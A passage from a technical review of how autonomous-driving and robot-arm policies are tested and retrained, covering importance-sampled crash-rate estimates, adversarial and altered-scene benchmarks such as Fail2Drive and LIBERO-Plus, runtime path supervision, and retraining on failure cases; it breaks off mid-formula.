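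Dangerous mistakes are so rare that most laps would contain none. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, therefore make them more frequent and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. At each moment, a program identifies the vehicle most likely to endanger the ego vehicle and raises the probability of its dangerous actions by a factor of up to 3,000. Each lap x then receives the weight

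W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

where P(x) is the lap's probability in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. The estimated crash rate is the weighted average over all laps.

For example, suppose a driver at a junction pulls out in front of the ego vehicle once in 100,000 encounters, and the ego vehicle crashes in half of these cases. The true risk per encounter is 0.000005. If the test makes the driver pull out 3,000 times as often, in 3% of encounters, the ego vehicle crashes in 1.5% of all encounters. Weighting each crash by 1/3,000 gives 0.015/3,000 = 0.000005, which is the true risk.

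The weights correct for the oversampling but not for mistakes in the traffic model. If real drivers pull out twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate for this type of crash is half what it should be.

The comparison with human drivers has other weaknesses. The simulator registers every contact, including those at less than 5 mph, while people often don't report minor bumps, so the thousandfold difference is probably too large. On the other hand, the researchers excluded laps in which Autoware got stuck. Even if the comparison overstates the difference tenfold, Autoware still crashes 100 times as often as people.

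The laps also revealed faults that the 14 scenarios had not. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around an entering car and then stopped for good. This happened only when the two cars were in certain relative positions. Autoware's developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction because its prediction module did not account for traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on.

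Some crashes happened because, when another driver ignored Autoware's right of way, Autoware did not slow down until that driver was already in its path. The other driver was at fault, but Autoware could have avoided some of these crashes by reacting earlier.

### A red-light runner in CARLA

The CARLA agent from the first section is a useful comparison because it has neither perception nor learned parts. In the tests by Fremont and colleagues, it failed to stay more than 5 m from a car running a red light in about 21% of runs on one map and 17% on another.

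The agent's light turned green when the other car came within a set distance, which varied between tests. This distance affected the result more than the other car's speed did. The agent failed most often at junctions with four-lane roads and a turn radius of about 6.5 m, because both cars tended to merge into the same lane at the same time.

These failures must come from the agent's hand-written planning and control or from test cases that no driver could pass. Fremont and colleagues did not separate these two causes. A violation is also less serious than a crash, since two cars can pass within 5 m of each other without touching.

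### End-to-end policies in adversarial traffic

UniAD and VAD, both from 2023, are end-to-end policies that researchers often use as baselines. Each plans a path from camera images and also outputs the objects it detects, which makes its mistakes easier to trace.

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, tested both policies in more than 500 traffic situations recorded by Waymo. An image-generating model produced the camera views. Each situation ran twice. In the first run, the surrounding vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the second, one of them became an adversary. A trained prediction model proposed 32 paths for this vehicle, and the program chose the one with the highest score:

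score = p · c^w₁ · e^(−w₂J)

Here p is the predicted probability of the path. The value c is higher the sooner the path would lead to a collision with the ego vehicle, assuming the ego vehicle drives as it did in the first run. J measures how jerky the movement is, and w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights.

| Policy | Traffic | Situations completed | Driving score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Recorded | 86.7% | 0.683 |
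| UniAD | Adversarial | 39.8% | 0.356 |
| VAD | Recorded | 80.6% | 0.615 |
| VAD | Adversarial | 40.8% | 0.340 |

Both policies stayed on the road about as well as before, so the extra failures involve other vehicles rather than a general loss of control. However, Geng and colleagues did not check how many of the crashes were avoidable. Their score favours paths that lead to an early collision and so leave the ego vehicle the least time to react.

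They attribute a typical crash to the adversary, not to image quality, because the generated images look realistic. But UniAD's average precision in detecting objects was 18.5% on generated images, compared with 37.9% on real ones. The adversary explains the difference between the two runs, but UniAD might have avoided some of the crashes with better images.

*DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested the same policies at four levels of difficulty, with 50 runs at each level. The tests used real streets reconstructed in 3D, with added vehicles that react to the ego vehicle.

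| Level | Vehicles within 50 m | Light | UniAD success rate | VAD success rate | UniAD driving score | VAD driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 to 3 | Clear day | 85.0% | 81.5% | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Medium | 4 to 8 | Day or overcast | 71.0% | 63.0% | 0.540 | 0.450 |
| Hard | 9 to 15 | Dusk, dawn or heavy cloud | 52.0% | 41.0% | 0.380 | 0.250 |
| Extreme | More than 15 | Night or glare | 31.0% | 22.0% | 0.195 | 0.120 |

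The other drivers also become more aggressive from level to level. They keep a constant speed at the easy level, cut in closely at the hard level, and brake suddenly or swerve at the extreme level. Because traffic, light and behaviour change together, it is impossible to tell from the scores which of them causes the most difficulty. A policy that fails at night among 16 vehicles may have failed to detect the car that braked, or may have detected it and planned badly. The Michigan risk levels are easier to interpret because each corresponds to a range of required braking.

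### Whether adversarial traffic is realistic

Whether a scenario is realistic is separate from whether a crash in it is avoidable. Testers looking for faults need avoidable crashes, even if the situation is unusual, while estimating the crash rate requires realistic traffic, including situations in which nobody could avoid a crash.

The Michigan cut-ins use initial gaps and speeds based on real traffic, but the other car then completes its lane change at constant speed whatever the ego vehicle does. The researchers chose this behaviour because it is easy to reproduce on a physical track. The test is harsher in this respect than real traffic, where many drivers would notice the ego vehicle and brake or return to their lane.

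In the tests by Geng and colleagues, the prediction model and the limit on jerkiness help keep each path plausible. The traffic as a whole is still unrealistic, because the adversary always takes the most dangerous plausible path. It also uses the ego vehicle's path from the first run, which no real driver could know. The failure rate of about 60% therefore measures how the policies handle a hostile driver, not how often they would crash in real traffic.

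Weights like those from Michigan could not turn this figure into a crash rate. Importance sampling works only if every situation that could lead to a crash has some chance of appearing in the test. Geng and colleagues' program always picks the path with the highest score, so the other 31 never appear. Weighting could correct the result only if the program chose among the paths at random, with dangerous ones more likely.

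Avoidability would be easier to check. Researchers could rerun each crash with a reference driver that knows every vehicle's true position and brakes after a fixed reaction time. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the policy could have too. If it doesn't, steering might still have prevented the crash.

### Ignoring a detected obstacle

*NeuroNCAP* (2024) provides better evidence that end-to-end policies cause avoidable crashes. It renders realistic camera views from recorded drives and adds a vehicle that is stationary in the road, approaches head-on or comes from the side. It tests UniAD and VAD with and without a correction step that adjusts the planned path to avoid obstacles. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

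| Policy | Stationary | Head-on | From the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD without correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The correction reduced UniAD's rate of collision with stationary vehicles by 53 percentage points and VAD's by 67.5, so without it at least those shares of runs must have ended in an avoidable crash. Stationary vehicles are also not adversarial, since they do nothing to provoke a collision.

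*NeuroNCAP* attributes UniAD's failures to its planner, because UniAD often detected the other vehicle correctly and still planned a path into it. The paper suggests this happened because the planner learned from recordings of normal driving, which differ too much from the dangerous test scenes. But *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a run in the same simulator in which UniAD did not detect a bus directly ahead. Without correction, about half of UniAD's 28,025 plans in that study would have led to a collision.

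Newer policies still collide often. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports a collision rate of 52.7% for the SparseDrive policy, and *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports 59.4% for a model that combines vision, language and driving. Neither rate is lower than that of VAD with the correction step.

A hand-written planner can contain a rule to brake for any object in its path, while an end-to-end policy learns only a tendency to do so from examples. Such a rule does not guarantee safety. Autoware had each pedestrian's exact position and still hit them in 79% of runs where they were away from a crossing, and the planner bug that DriveFuzz found made it ignore cars that cut in. The two designs differ more clearly in how they can be repaired. Autoware's developers could correct the code that left the car stuck in the roundabout, but UniAD's collisions with vehicles it has detected do not come from any single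 line of code.

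## Driving and robot policies on matched familiar and altered scenes

The tests of UniAD and VAD at four levels of difficulty changed several things at once, so the cause of the failures was unclear. In a matched pair of test cases, the policy drives the same stretch of road twice, with the same traffic and destination, and only one thing differs. Any difference in score beyond random variation between runs must come from that change.

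### One hundred pairs of routes

For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 such pairs in the CARLA simulator. The routes average 219 m and lie in Town13, a 100 km² map with housing, industry and countryside. The familiar route in each pair contains either a standard CARLA scenario or ordinary driving. The altered route makes one addition or change not found in the standard scenarios. For example, a pig crosses the road instead of a pedestrian. The altered scenarios fall into 17 classes, and the benchmark's rules forbid training on any of them.

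The researchers tested seven learned policies, running each three times with different random seeds. The success rate is the share of routes that a policy completes without a collision or similar infraction.

| Policy | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
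| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

On the altered routes, the learned policies' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. A policy can show a small drop because it already fails on many familiar routes. Orion had the smallest drop but still failed on more than half of the altered routes.

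Newer policies drive much better than older ones on the familiar routes, but their success rates fall about as much on the altered ones. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists results for five newer policies, with relative drops in success rate of 17% to 29%. The best of the five, BridgeDrive, succeeded on 95% of familiar routes and 75% of altered ones.

The rule-based expert performed almost as well on the altered routes as on the familiar ones, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, while the learned policies had never encountered them. The result is therefore not evidence that hand-written planners generalize better. It does show that the altered routes are passable, which the adversarial traffic tests in the previous section did not establish for theirs. Since the expert succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, most of the learned policies' failures were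 avoidable.

### Which changes cause failures

Gerstenecker and colleagues broke down results by type of change using only the four policies that drove reliably on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They took the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, which also gives credit for partly successful runs. The last figure in the table is an average of the four policies' published results.

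| Category | What the altered route requires | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A response rarely seen in training, such as waiting at a blocked road | −53.6% |
| Lateral avoidance | Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | −33.6% |
| Longitudinal control | Braking for an unfamiliar object | −7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | No response | −4.4% |

In the behaviour category, the familiar route usually has no hazard, so the comparison is between a blocked road and an open one. Blocked roads are harder, so some of the 53.6% would remain even if they were common in training. The lateral category mostly compares an unfamiliar obstacle with a standard one in the same place, so its 33.6% is a better measure of the effect of unfamiliarity.

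The nearly stable performance with irrelevant objects is also less reassuring than it looks. A policy that ignores everything unfamiliar will correctly keep driving past a construction site beside the road, but it will also crash into an unfamiliar object in the lane.

### Obstacles, walls and pedestrians

All four policies did very badly when the obstacle in their lane was an unfamiliar object. TransFuser++ had the highest combined score, at 22.8 out of 100, and the other three scored between 11 and 12. In one run, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the policy drew no box around it and did not avoid it. Many of these obstacles came from the same library of 3D models as CARLA's standard ones, so a different graphics style is unlikely to be the main reason for these failures.

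When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, the car had to stop and wait 60 seconds until they disappeared. TransFuser++ coped best, with a drop of 26.7%. Its two crashes would look alike in the score but had different causes. One began with a missed detection, while in the other it detected the vehicle ahead and still planned to drive at full speed.

All four policies failed every run with a wall across the road, and their combined scores fell from about 100 to zero. Four of the five walls carried a life-size picture of a road. SimLingo, which can describe the scene in words, planned a path along the pictured road and correctly mentioned a car in the picture. The picture cannot fully explain the failures, because the policies also hit the wall without a road on it, and TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures distance regardless of what is pictured on the wall.

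Some policies' responses to construction sites depended heavily on one type of object. With the main warning sign removed, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.2 to zero, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.7 to 56.1. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when the cones were removed, although the large warning sign was still in the lane. A fall that large is hard to attribute to chance, even though these results probably come from very few routes. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, which leaves about six per class, and each class contains several variants.

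Cars parked at odd angles caused a milder problem. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often drew the bounding box as if the car stood in CARLA's usual parking position. They sometimes still got past, because the manoeuvre was nearly the same. This error resembles the image classifiers' trouble with unusual poses, but here the cars stayed upright and only faced different directions, as cars on real streets do.

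In another scenario, a small group of pedestrians walked along the lane ahead. The policies tended to come too close and hit the pedestrians when they paused. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of runs. It slowed down, but its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

Policies were much better at braking for unfamiliar things. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often responded correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat like a person's, but tended to miss pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had more collisions when an ordinary car took their right of way than when an emergency vehicle did. In CARLA's standard version of that scenario, only emergency vehicles do this.

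With snow or stickers on the stop sign, SimLingo's stopping infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs. SimLingo still recognized the sign and stopped, but too far from the line for CARLA to count the stop, so the increase is partly due to the test oracle.

### A planner with true object positions

PlanT 2.0 is a planner trained to imitate an earlier version of the rule-based expert. It has no perception of its own, so the simulator gives it the route, a coarse map and a list of nearby objects with their types, positions, sizes, headings and speeds. Its performance fell the most on the altered routes, and it ended up slightly behind TransFuser++, which drives from a camera and lidar. This suggests that poor perception was not the main cause of the failures, because PlanT 2.0 should then have had the smallest drop.

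This argument is weaker for some scenarios because the object list is incomplete. According to *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), the list includes pedestrians only while they are moving, and static objects only if they belong to a construction site. The Fail2Drive tests must have supplied some other objects, because PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox. But if the rule for pedestrians still applied, a person who paused in the lane would have disappeared from the planner's input, much as happened when Apollo's detector lost a pedestrian for a few frames.

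These gaps cannot explain the crashes at construction sites or on roads blocked by trucks and vans, since the sites' warning signs are on the list and trucks and vans count as vehicles. In those cases the planner had the obstacle's exact position and drove into it, so better perception alone would not have prevented the crashes.

The same researchers had found several of the planner's weaknesses about five months earlier in open-loop tests. They took recorded situations, moved or removed objects by hand, and looked at how the plan changed:

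- When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane or to the right of its usual position, PlanT 2.0 still swerved as if the site blocked its own lane in the usual way.
- When they placed the car closer to an obstacle, the planned lane change became no steeper, and the path ran into the obstacle.
- When they turned the waiting car by 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving, despite oncoming traffic.
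- When a parked car was about to pull out, the planner slowed down at first, but at distances below 6 m it planned to drive on at 36 km/h.
- When they raised the speed limit, the planned stopping point moved closer to a pedestrian crossing the road.

The third result comes from how the expert drives in the training data. It overtakes only once the road is clear, so the road ahead was nearly always free when the car was turned, and the planner learned to treat the car's own angle as a sign that it could go. Gerstenecker and colleagues trace most of the other errors to the training data too, in which the expert performs the same few manoeuvres around the same few obstacles.

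The simulator can add to the problem, as it did with the parked car. CARLA uses the approaching vehicle's speed to set when the parked car pulls out. PlanT 2.0 recognized the arrangement of parked cars and braked early, which delayed the parked car's exit. When the car then cut in late, a situation that never occurs in the planner's training data, the planner accelerated.

These tests used only a few hand-picked scenes, but Fail2Drive confirmed the dependence on cones in closed-loop driving. PlanT 2.0 hit construction sites that had no cones, and it made full evasive manoeuvres for a site beside the road and for the mailbox, which stood on the centre line much as a cone would. Its score in the irrelevant-objects category fell by 13.7%, the largest drop of the four policies.

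Both routes in a matched pair use the same roads, so the 22.8% does not include any loss from driving in an unfamiliar town, which can be large. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed Town13 from PlanT 2.0's training data, its score on CARLA's official Town13 routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4. However, almost 40% of the original data came from Town13, so removing it also made the training data less varied, which may explain part of the drop.

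### Checking the plan while driving

AutoAgent0, which researchers at UCLA, Carnegie Mellon and two other universities published in October 2026, leaves the driving policy unchanged and supervises it on the road. A separate detector lists the objects around the car, and a hand-written program scores each path that the policy proposes:

score = C · D · P · (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

C is 0 if the path leads to a collision within the next few seconds and 1 otherwise. D is 1 if the path ends on a lane, 0.5 on the hard shoulder and 0 off the road. P is 0 if the path leaves too little time to avoid a pedestrian. T is 1 if the path leaves enough time to avoid everyone. E measures progress from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the path ends near the middle of a lane. The system rejects any path that scores below 0.43. A safe path that makes no progress scores 7/12 = 0.58 and passes if it ends near the middle of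 the lane. If it ends in the lane but too far from the middle, it scores 5/12 = 0.42 and is rejected.

If no proposed path passes, a vision-language model processes the camera image and selects one of 15 manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing on the left. The program generates several versions of the manoeuvre and scores them the same way. If all of them fail, the model receives the reasons and can select again. After three failed attempts, the car brakes.

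*AutoAgent0* reports success rates for three policies with and without this supervision. Only UniAD is among the original seven.

| Policy | Familiar, alone | Familiar, supervised | Altered, alone | Altered, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 36.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% | 69.0% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 85.7% | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 95.3% | 75.0% | 85.3% |

The gains from supervision are large, and for SparseDriveV2 and BridgeDrive they are clearly larger on the altered routes. But UniAD uses only cameras, while the supervising system also has lidar, radar and a detailed map. The supervising system's detector includes two extra modules, for pedestrians and static obstacles, which the researchers trained in CARLA. They did not measure how much of the improvement comes from these modules.

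Tests with parts of the system switched off show that rejecting bad paths reduced collisions, but raising the success rate also required better perception and another way to act. On all 200 routes, SparseDriveV2 alone had 0.445 collisions per route and a success rate of 63.4%. Checking its paths and braking when none passed reduced collisions to 0.095 per route, but success also fell to 60.0% because the car often stopped and never got going again. Better scene information and the recovery manoeuvres raised success to 83.4%. When the researchers replaced the detector's output with the simulator's true objects, success reached 90.3%, so perception errors still accounted for a good part of the remaining failures.

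Steering around unfamiliar obstacles remains the weakest category. Success rose by 18 percentage points, but many runs that had ended in a crash now ended in a stop, because none of the 15 manoeuvres fitted into the available space.

The system is also currently too slow for the road. The vision-language model typically took about four seconds to choose a manoeuvre, during which the simulator was paused. A real car travelling at 30 km/h would cover about 35 m in that time. The car could brake while waiting, but the published success rates do not account for this delay. The underlying policy also does not learn from its rejected plans, so without supervision it would repeat the same mistakes.

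### Robot arms in altered scenes

Similar experiments have tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output a robot arm's movements. Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes, and many models succeed more than 90% of the time.

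*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed these scenes in seven ways, one at a time, to create 10,030 test cases. On the original scenes, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 97.1%. The table shows their success rates after each change, along with those of MCF-Proto, a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
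|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 66.0% |
| Camera position | 13.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Arrangement of objects | 68.9% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 98.3% |

The gap is much smaller for newer models. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5, the successor to π0, scored 84.6% overall on the altered scenes. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another newer model scored 96.8% on the original scenes and 80.0% on the altered ones, a relative drop of 17%.

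The averages hide a contrast that also appears in the driving results. Several models did almost as well as before when Fei and colleagues added irrelevant objects to the table, but much worse when the object to be picked up was in a different place. Only the second change requires the arm to move differently.

The models tolerated reworded instructions, but tests showed that OpenVLA-OFT did so because it was ignoring the instruction. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with a blank instruction. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object. A score that barely changes can therefore mean either that a policy copes with a change or that it never used the altered information.

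Making two changes at once reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success more than expected from their separate effects. The share of successes that remained under both changes was consistently below the product of the shares that remained under each change alone. For most of Abbas and Deny's image classifiers, the two values were close.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved objects further and found even larger failures. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped from over 90% to almost zero, and their arms reached for the place where the object had stood in training. When the object was removed, the arm still closed its gripper on empty air. A later model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) has the same weakness. Its success rate fell from 98.4% on the original tasks to 8.8% after objects were moved.

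LIBERO-PRO's scores for changed tasks are less reliable because they depend on which instruction the tester gives the model. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that π0.5 averaged 1% on the benchmark's leaderboard but 26% in an independent test that used the instruction for the new task.

An older study, *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), used a design closer to Fail2Drive's. It repeated 1,434 successful runs by models from 2022 to 2024, changing one thing each time. The models succeeded again in 61.3% of repeats under different lighting and in 34.0% with a slightly moved camera. Some of this loss may be due to chance, since a model that succeeds half the time in a given scene would fail half of the repeats even if nothing changed. Fail2Drive avoids this bias because it runs both routes of every pair, whether or not the policy succeeds on the first.

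Driving and robot-arm policies both cope fairly well when the right action is the same as in training, and often fail when it has to differ. Driving around an unfamiliar obstacle is an exception, since the manoeuvre is standard and only the obstacle is new. Fail2Drive never moves the car's cameras, so it does not test whether driving policies share the arms' sensitivity to camera position.

Like PlanT 2.0, Singh and Kanjilal's robot policy, RageVLA, works from a list of object positions, which it estimates from camera images. Its training scenes place objects and furniture almost anywhere within reach. When objects moved or the task changed, RageVLA succeeded in 55% of runs on average, compared with at most 11% for six earlier models on the leaderboard. To check that it used the positions, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled them among the objects while leaving the images correct, and success on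 one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. They argue that a list of positions helps only if the training scenes vary enough to make it worth using, which would explain why PlanT 2.0 gained so little from its list. They did not vary the objects' colours or textures in training, and RageVLA's weakest result was on long tasks in which the objects looked different.

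## What retraining on the failures repairs

Retraining can test an explanation for a failure as well as repair the network. If a detector fails on overlapping cars because its training set contained too few of them, retraining it with more such images should reduce the failures. If the failures decrease, missing data was at least part of the cause. Otherwise, the added examples may be too few, the network may be too small, or the image may lack the necessary information.

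An improvement after retraining on failures is convincing only if the same amount of other new data would not have produced it and the network has not become worse elsewhere, but few studies check both.

### Adding counterexamples to the training set

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) introduced the basic method. Its program pastes pictures of one to three cars onto road backgrounds, runs the SqueezeDet detector on each image, and saves the images where precision or recall is below 75%. Half of these counterexamples go into the training set, and the other half become a test set.

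After training on 1,500 ordinary images, SqueezeDet had over 98% precision and recall on new ones. Random sampling then found 1,500 counterexamples, half of which were reserved for testing. SqueezeDet's precision on that half was 61.7%. Adding the other half to the training data raised it to 76.3%. Using standard augmentation instead, which cropped, flipped and blurred existing training images, raised it to 69.1%.

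These gains are larger than the actual repair, because the test images were selected for the original detector's mistakes. A second detector trained on the same data would fail on partly different images, so it would score higher on this set without any repair. The detector trained with standard augmentation had the same advantage, so the 7-point gap between the two methods is a fairer measure. Dreossi and colleagues did not test adding 750 new images that weren't selected for failures, so some of that gap may come from adding new scenes of any kind.

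The researchers also repeated the cycle of finding counterexamples and retraining on them. Finding enough counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. Failures had therefore become rarer among the scenes this program can produce. But earlier repairs did not always last. The best second-round detector had a precision of 86% on the first round's test counterexamples, while the third-round detectors scored between 71% and 84%.

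The variety of the counterexamples matters too. Guided searches tend to produce similar ones, as Dreossi and colleagues note in their later paper on VerifAI. In the 2018 study, counterexamples from a guided search raised recall by only 6 points on average, compared with over 14 for each of the unguided methods. Precision rose about as much with the guided search as with the unguided methods.

### Overlapping cars and close cars

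Fremont and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so more data cannot explain the improvements. To address the overlap problem, they replaced 250 of the 5,000 "Driving in the Matrix" images with Scenic images of one car partly hidden behind another. Over eight training runs, average precision on new overlap images rose from 62.8% to 68.9%. Performance on the original Matrix test set did not change.

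The rise in precision is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. Recall on the overlap images rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. The added images also differ from the Matrix images in the number and placement of their cars, and the detector may have learned these features instead of overlap. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Fremont and colleagues report that the result held in a similar experiment that started from Scenic images of two cars.

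The second repair began with the single car that SqueezeDet had detected as three cars. Fremont and colleagues replaced 400 of the 4,000 general training images with one of three alternative sets, then tested each resulting detector on 400 general images.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
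| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars seen at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Retraining with images of close cars reduced the share of wrong boxes by about a quarter, from 17.1% to 12.6%. This supports the explanation that the original training set contained too few close cars. Recall fell by about one percentage point, which may be noise, since the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

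Retraining on copies of the failed image made the detector worse, presumably because it overfitted to one car in one place. The copies also replaced 400 varied images, 40% of all those with a single car, so losing those images may explain some of the harm. Restricting the close cars to a shallow angle removed most of the improvement, even though angle had seemed to contribute to the original failure. The retraining images therefore have to cover a broader range of scenes than the failure that prompted them.

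### Retraining the taxiing network

Retraining Boeing's TaxiNet had a larger effect. Fremont and colleagues generated three new training sets, each the same size as the original, and left the controller unchanged. The first two covered all the conditions in the test scenario, one using random sampling and the other a Halton sequence, which spaces the samples more evenly. The third contained extra images from the start of the runway and the area around the crossing.

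| Training set | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Varied, random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied, evenly spaced | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the start and crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

After retraining on varied images, TaxiNet performed consistently throughout the day under every type of cloud. The same kind of network could therefore learn to handle dim light and the plane's shadow, so the earlier failures must have come from the original training data.

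Failures at the crossing were harder to repair. With the third training set, the plane rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline, probably because more training images cannot restore the hidden markings.

The third network also did worse than the other two on the rest of the runway, outside the two emphasized areas. Images of these stretches made up 60% of the random set but only 15% of the third network's set. Because the sets were the same size, the third network had a quarter as many examples from these stretches as the random set provided.

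Even the best network failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system. The test runs were new but came from the same scenario as the training images. So the tests show that the network handles new combinations of conditions from its training, but not how it would perform on another runway.

### Why narrow additions can hurt

In a further experiment, Fremont and colleagues took the network that had scored 82% and trained it further on its old images plus 20% new ones. The score rose to 85% when the new images came from the whole scenario, stayed at 82% when they came from conditions in which a guided search had found failures, and fell to 73% when they showed only the crossing.

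For the crossing images, the right comparison is with the network that scored 85%, because it received the same amount of extra data. Compared with that network, concentrating on the known failure lowered the score by 12 points.

This result may have arisen because a network uses the same weights for every image, so a change that reduces its error at the crossing can increase it elsewhere. With the markings hidden, the network may have learned to estimate the aircraft's position from other details, such as the edge of the grass, that are misleading on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues did not test this explanation. A loss of variety in the training set cannot explain the result, because the old images stayed in the set. Images of the crossing, a 200 m stretch that makes up a tenth of the runway, rose only from about 10% to 25% of the set.

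*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* reports more success from adding images to a TaxiNet network's original training data. The researchers took images from unsafe states on one runway, in the morning and at night, and repeated them often enough to influence training. They also kept enough safe images to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. Overall, the set of unsafe states shrank by 20%.

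The researchers then tested the retrained network on a runway that had supplied none of the added images. Its average estimation error was 10% lower than the old network's there, so the repair carried over. But the test also revealed two problems that a test on the first runway alone would have missed: the new network did worse than the old one in one region, and the plane still failed where another runway merged from the right, a layout missing from the added images.

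### Policies retrained on their own mistakes

In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to UniAD, an end-to-end driving policy. They used a vision-language model to describe why UniAD's planned paths led to collisions in recorded training scenes. They then produced similar scenes with a video generator and trained UniAD further on the old and new data together.

After retraining on video generated to target the failures, the share of plans that would have led to a collision on separate validation scenes fell from 0.31% to 0.19%. Duplicating random training scenes gave 0.35%, and generating video without targeting the failures gave 0.31%. Unlike in the taxiing experiment, the targeted data was clearly more useful than untargeted data of the same kind.

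These percentages are based on a small number of failures, which fell from 22 to 19, 16 and finally 14 over three rounds. Each round also introduced new failures (one, three and four, respectively). Ma and colleagues say that their method corrects 62.5% of failures, but their counts do not support this. In the last round, 10 of the previous 16 failures remained, which is 62.5%, so the figure seems to be the share that the method did not correct. The test was also open-loop, so it does not show whether UniAD would have driven more safely.

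In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) retrained a vision-language-action driving model and tested it on NAVSIM scenes reserved for evaluation. They ran the model on its training scenes and collected the plans that hit something or left the road. For each failed plan, they searched a library of human drives for the most similar path that would be safe in that scene. They then trained the model on a description of the mistake and the corrected path.

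Retraining the model on corrections to its failures raised its NAVSIM score only from 87.7 to 88.6. Using the human driver's actual path as the correction gave 88.2. The model had already trained on the human path in every one of these scenes and still failed in some, so a lack of examples of the right action there cannot have caused the failures.

A further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out plans and learns from their scores, brought the result to 91.7. The scoring ranked every safe plan above every unsafe one and counted progress only for safe plans. Without the corrections, the model reached 91.2 after the same stage, so reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement. The corrections mainly made the model more cautious, raising its collision-avoidance score from 97.8 to 98.7 but lowering its progress score from 88.8 to 87.2.

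### Training against adversarial traffic

A policy can also train in traffic that adapts to its weaknesses, but this can produce crashes that no action would have prevented. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, point out that every action then leads to roughly the same penalty, so the policy cannot learn which was better and may become overcautious. They therefore trained their traffic generator to prefer dangerous situations that a rule-based driver could resolve, and chose among these according to the policy's current ability. They report up to 40.6% fewer training steps than a baseline method, with fewer collisions in both normal and adversarial traffic.

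*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a method called ADV-0 that alternates between training the policy and training the adversary. The adversary is another vehicle with several possible paths. The program chooses path k with probability

P(k) = exp(−J_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(−J_j/τ)

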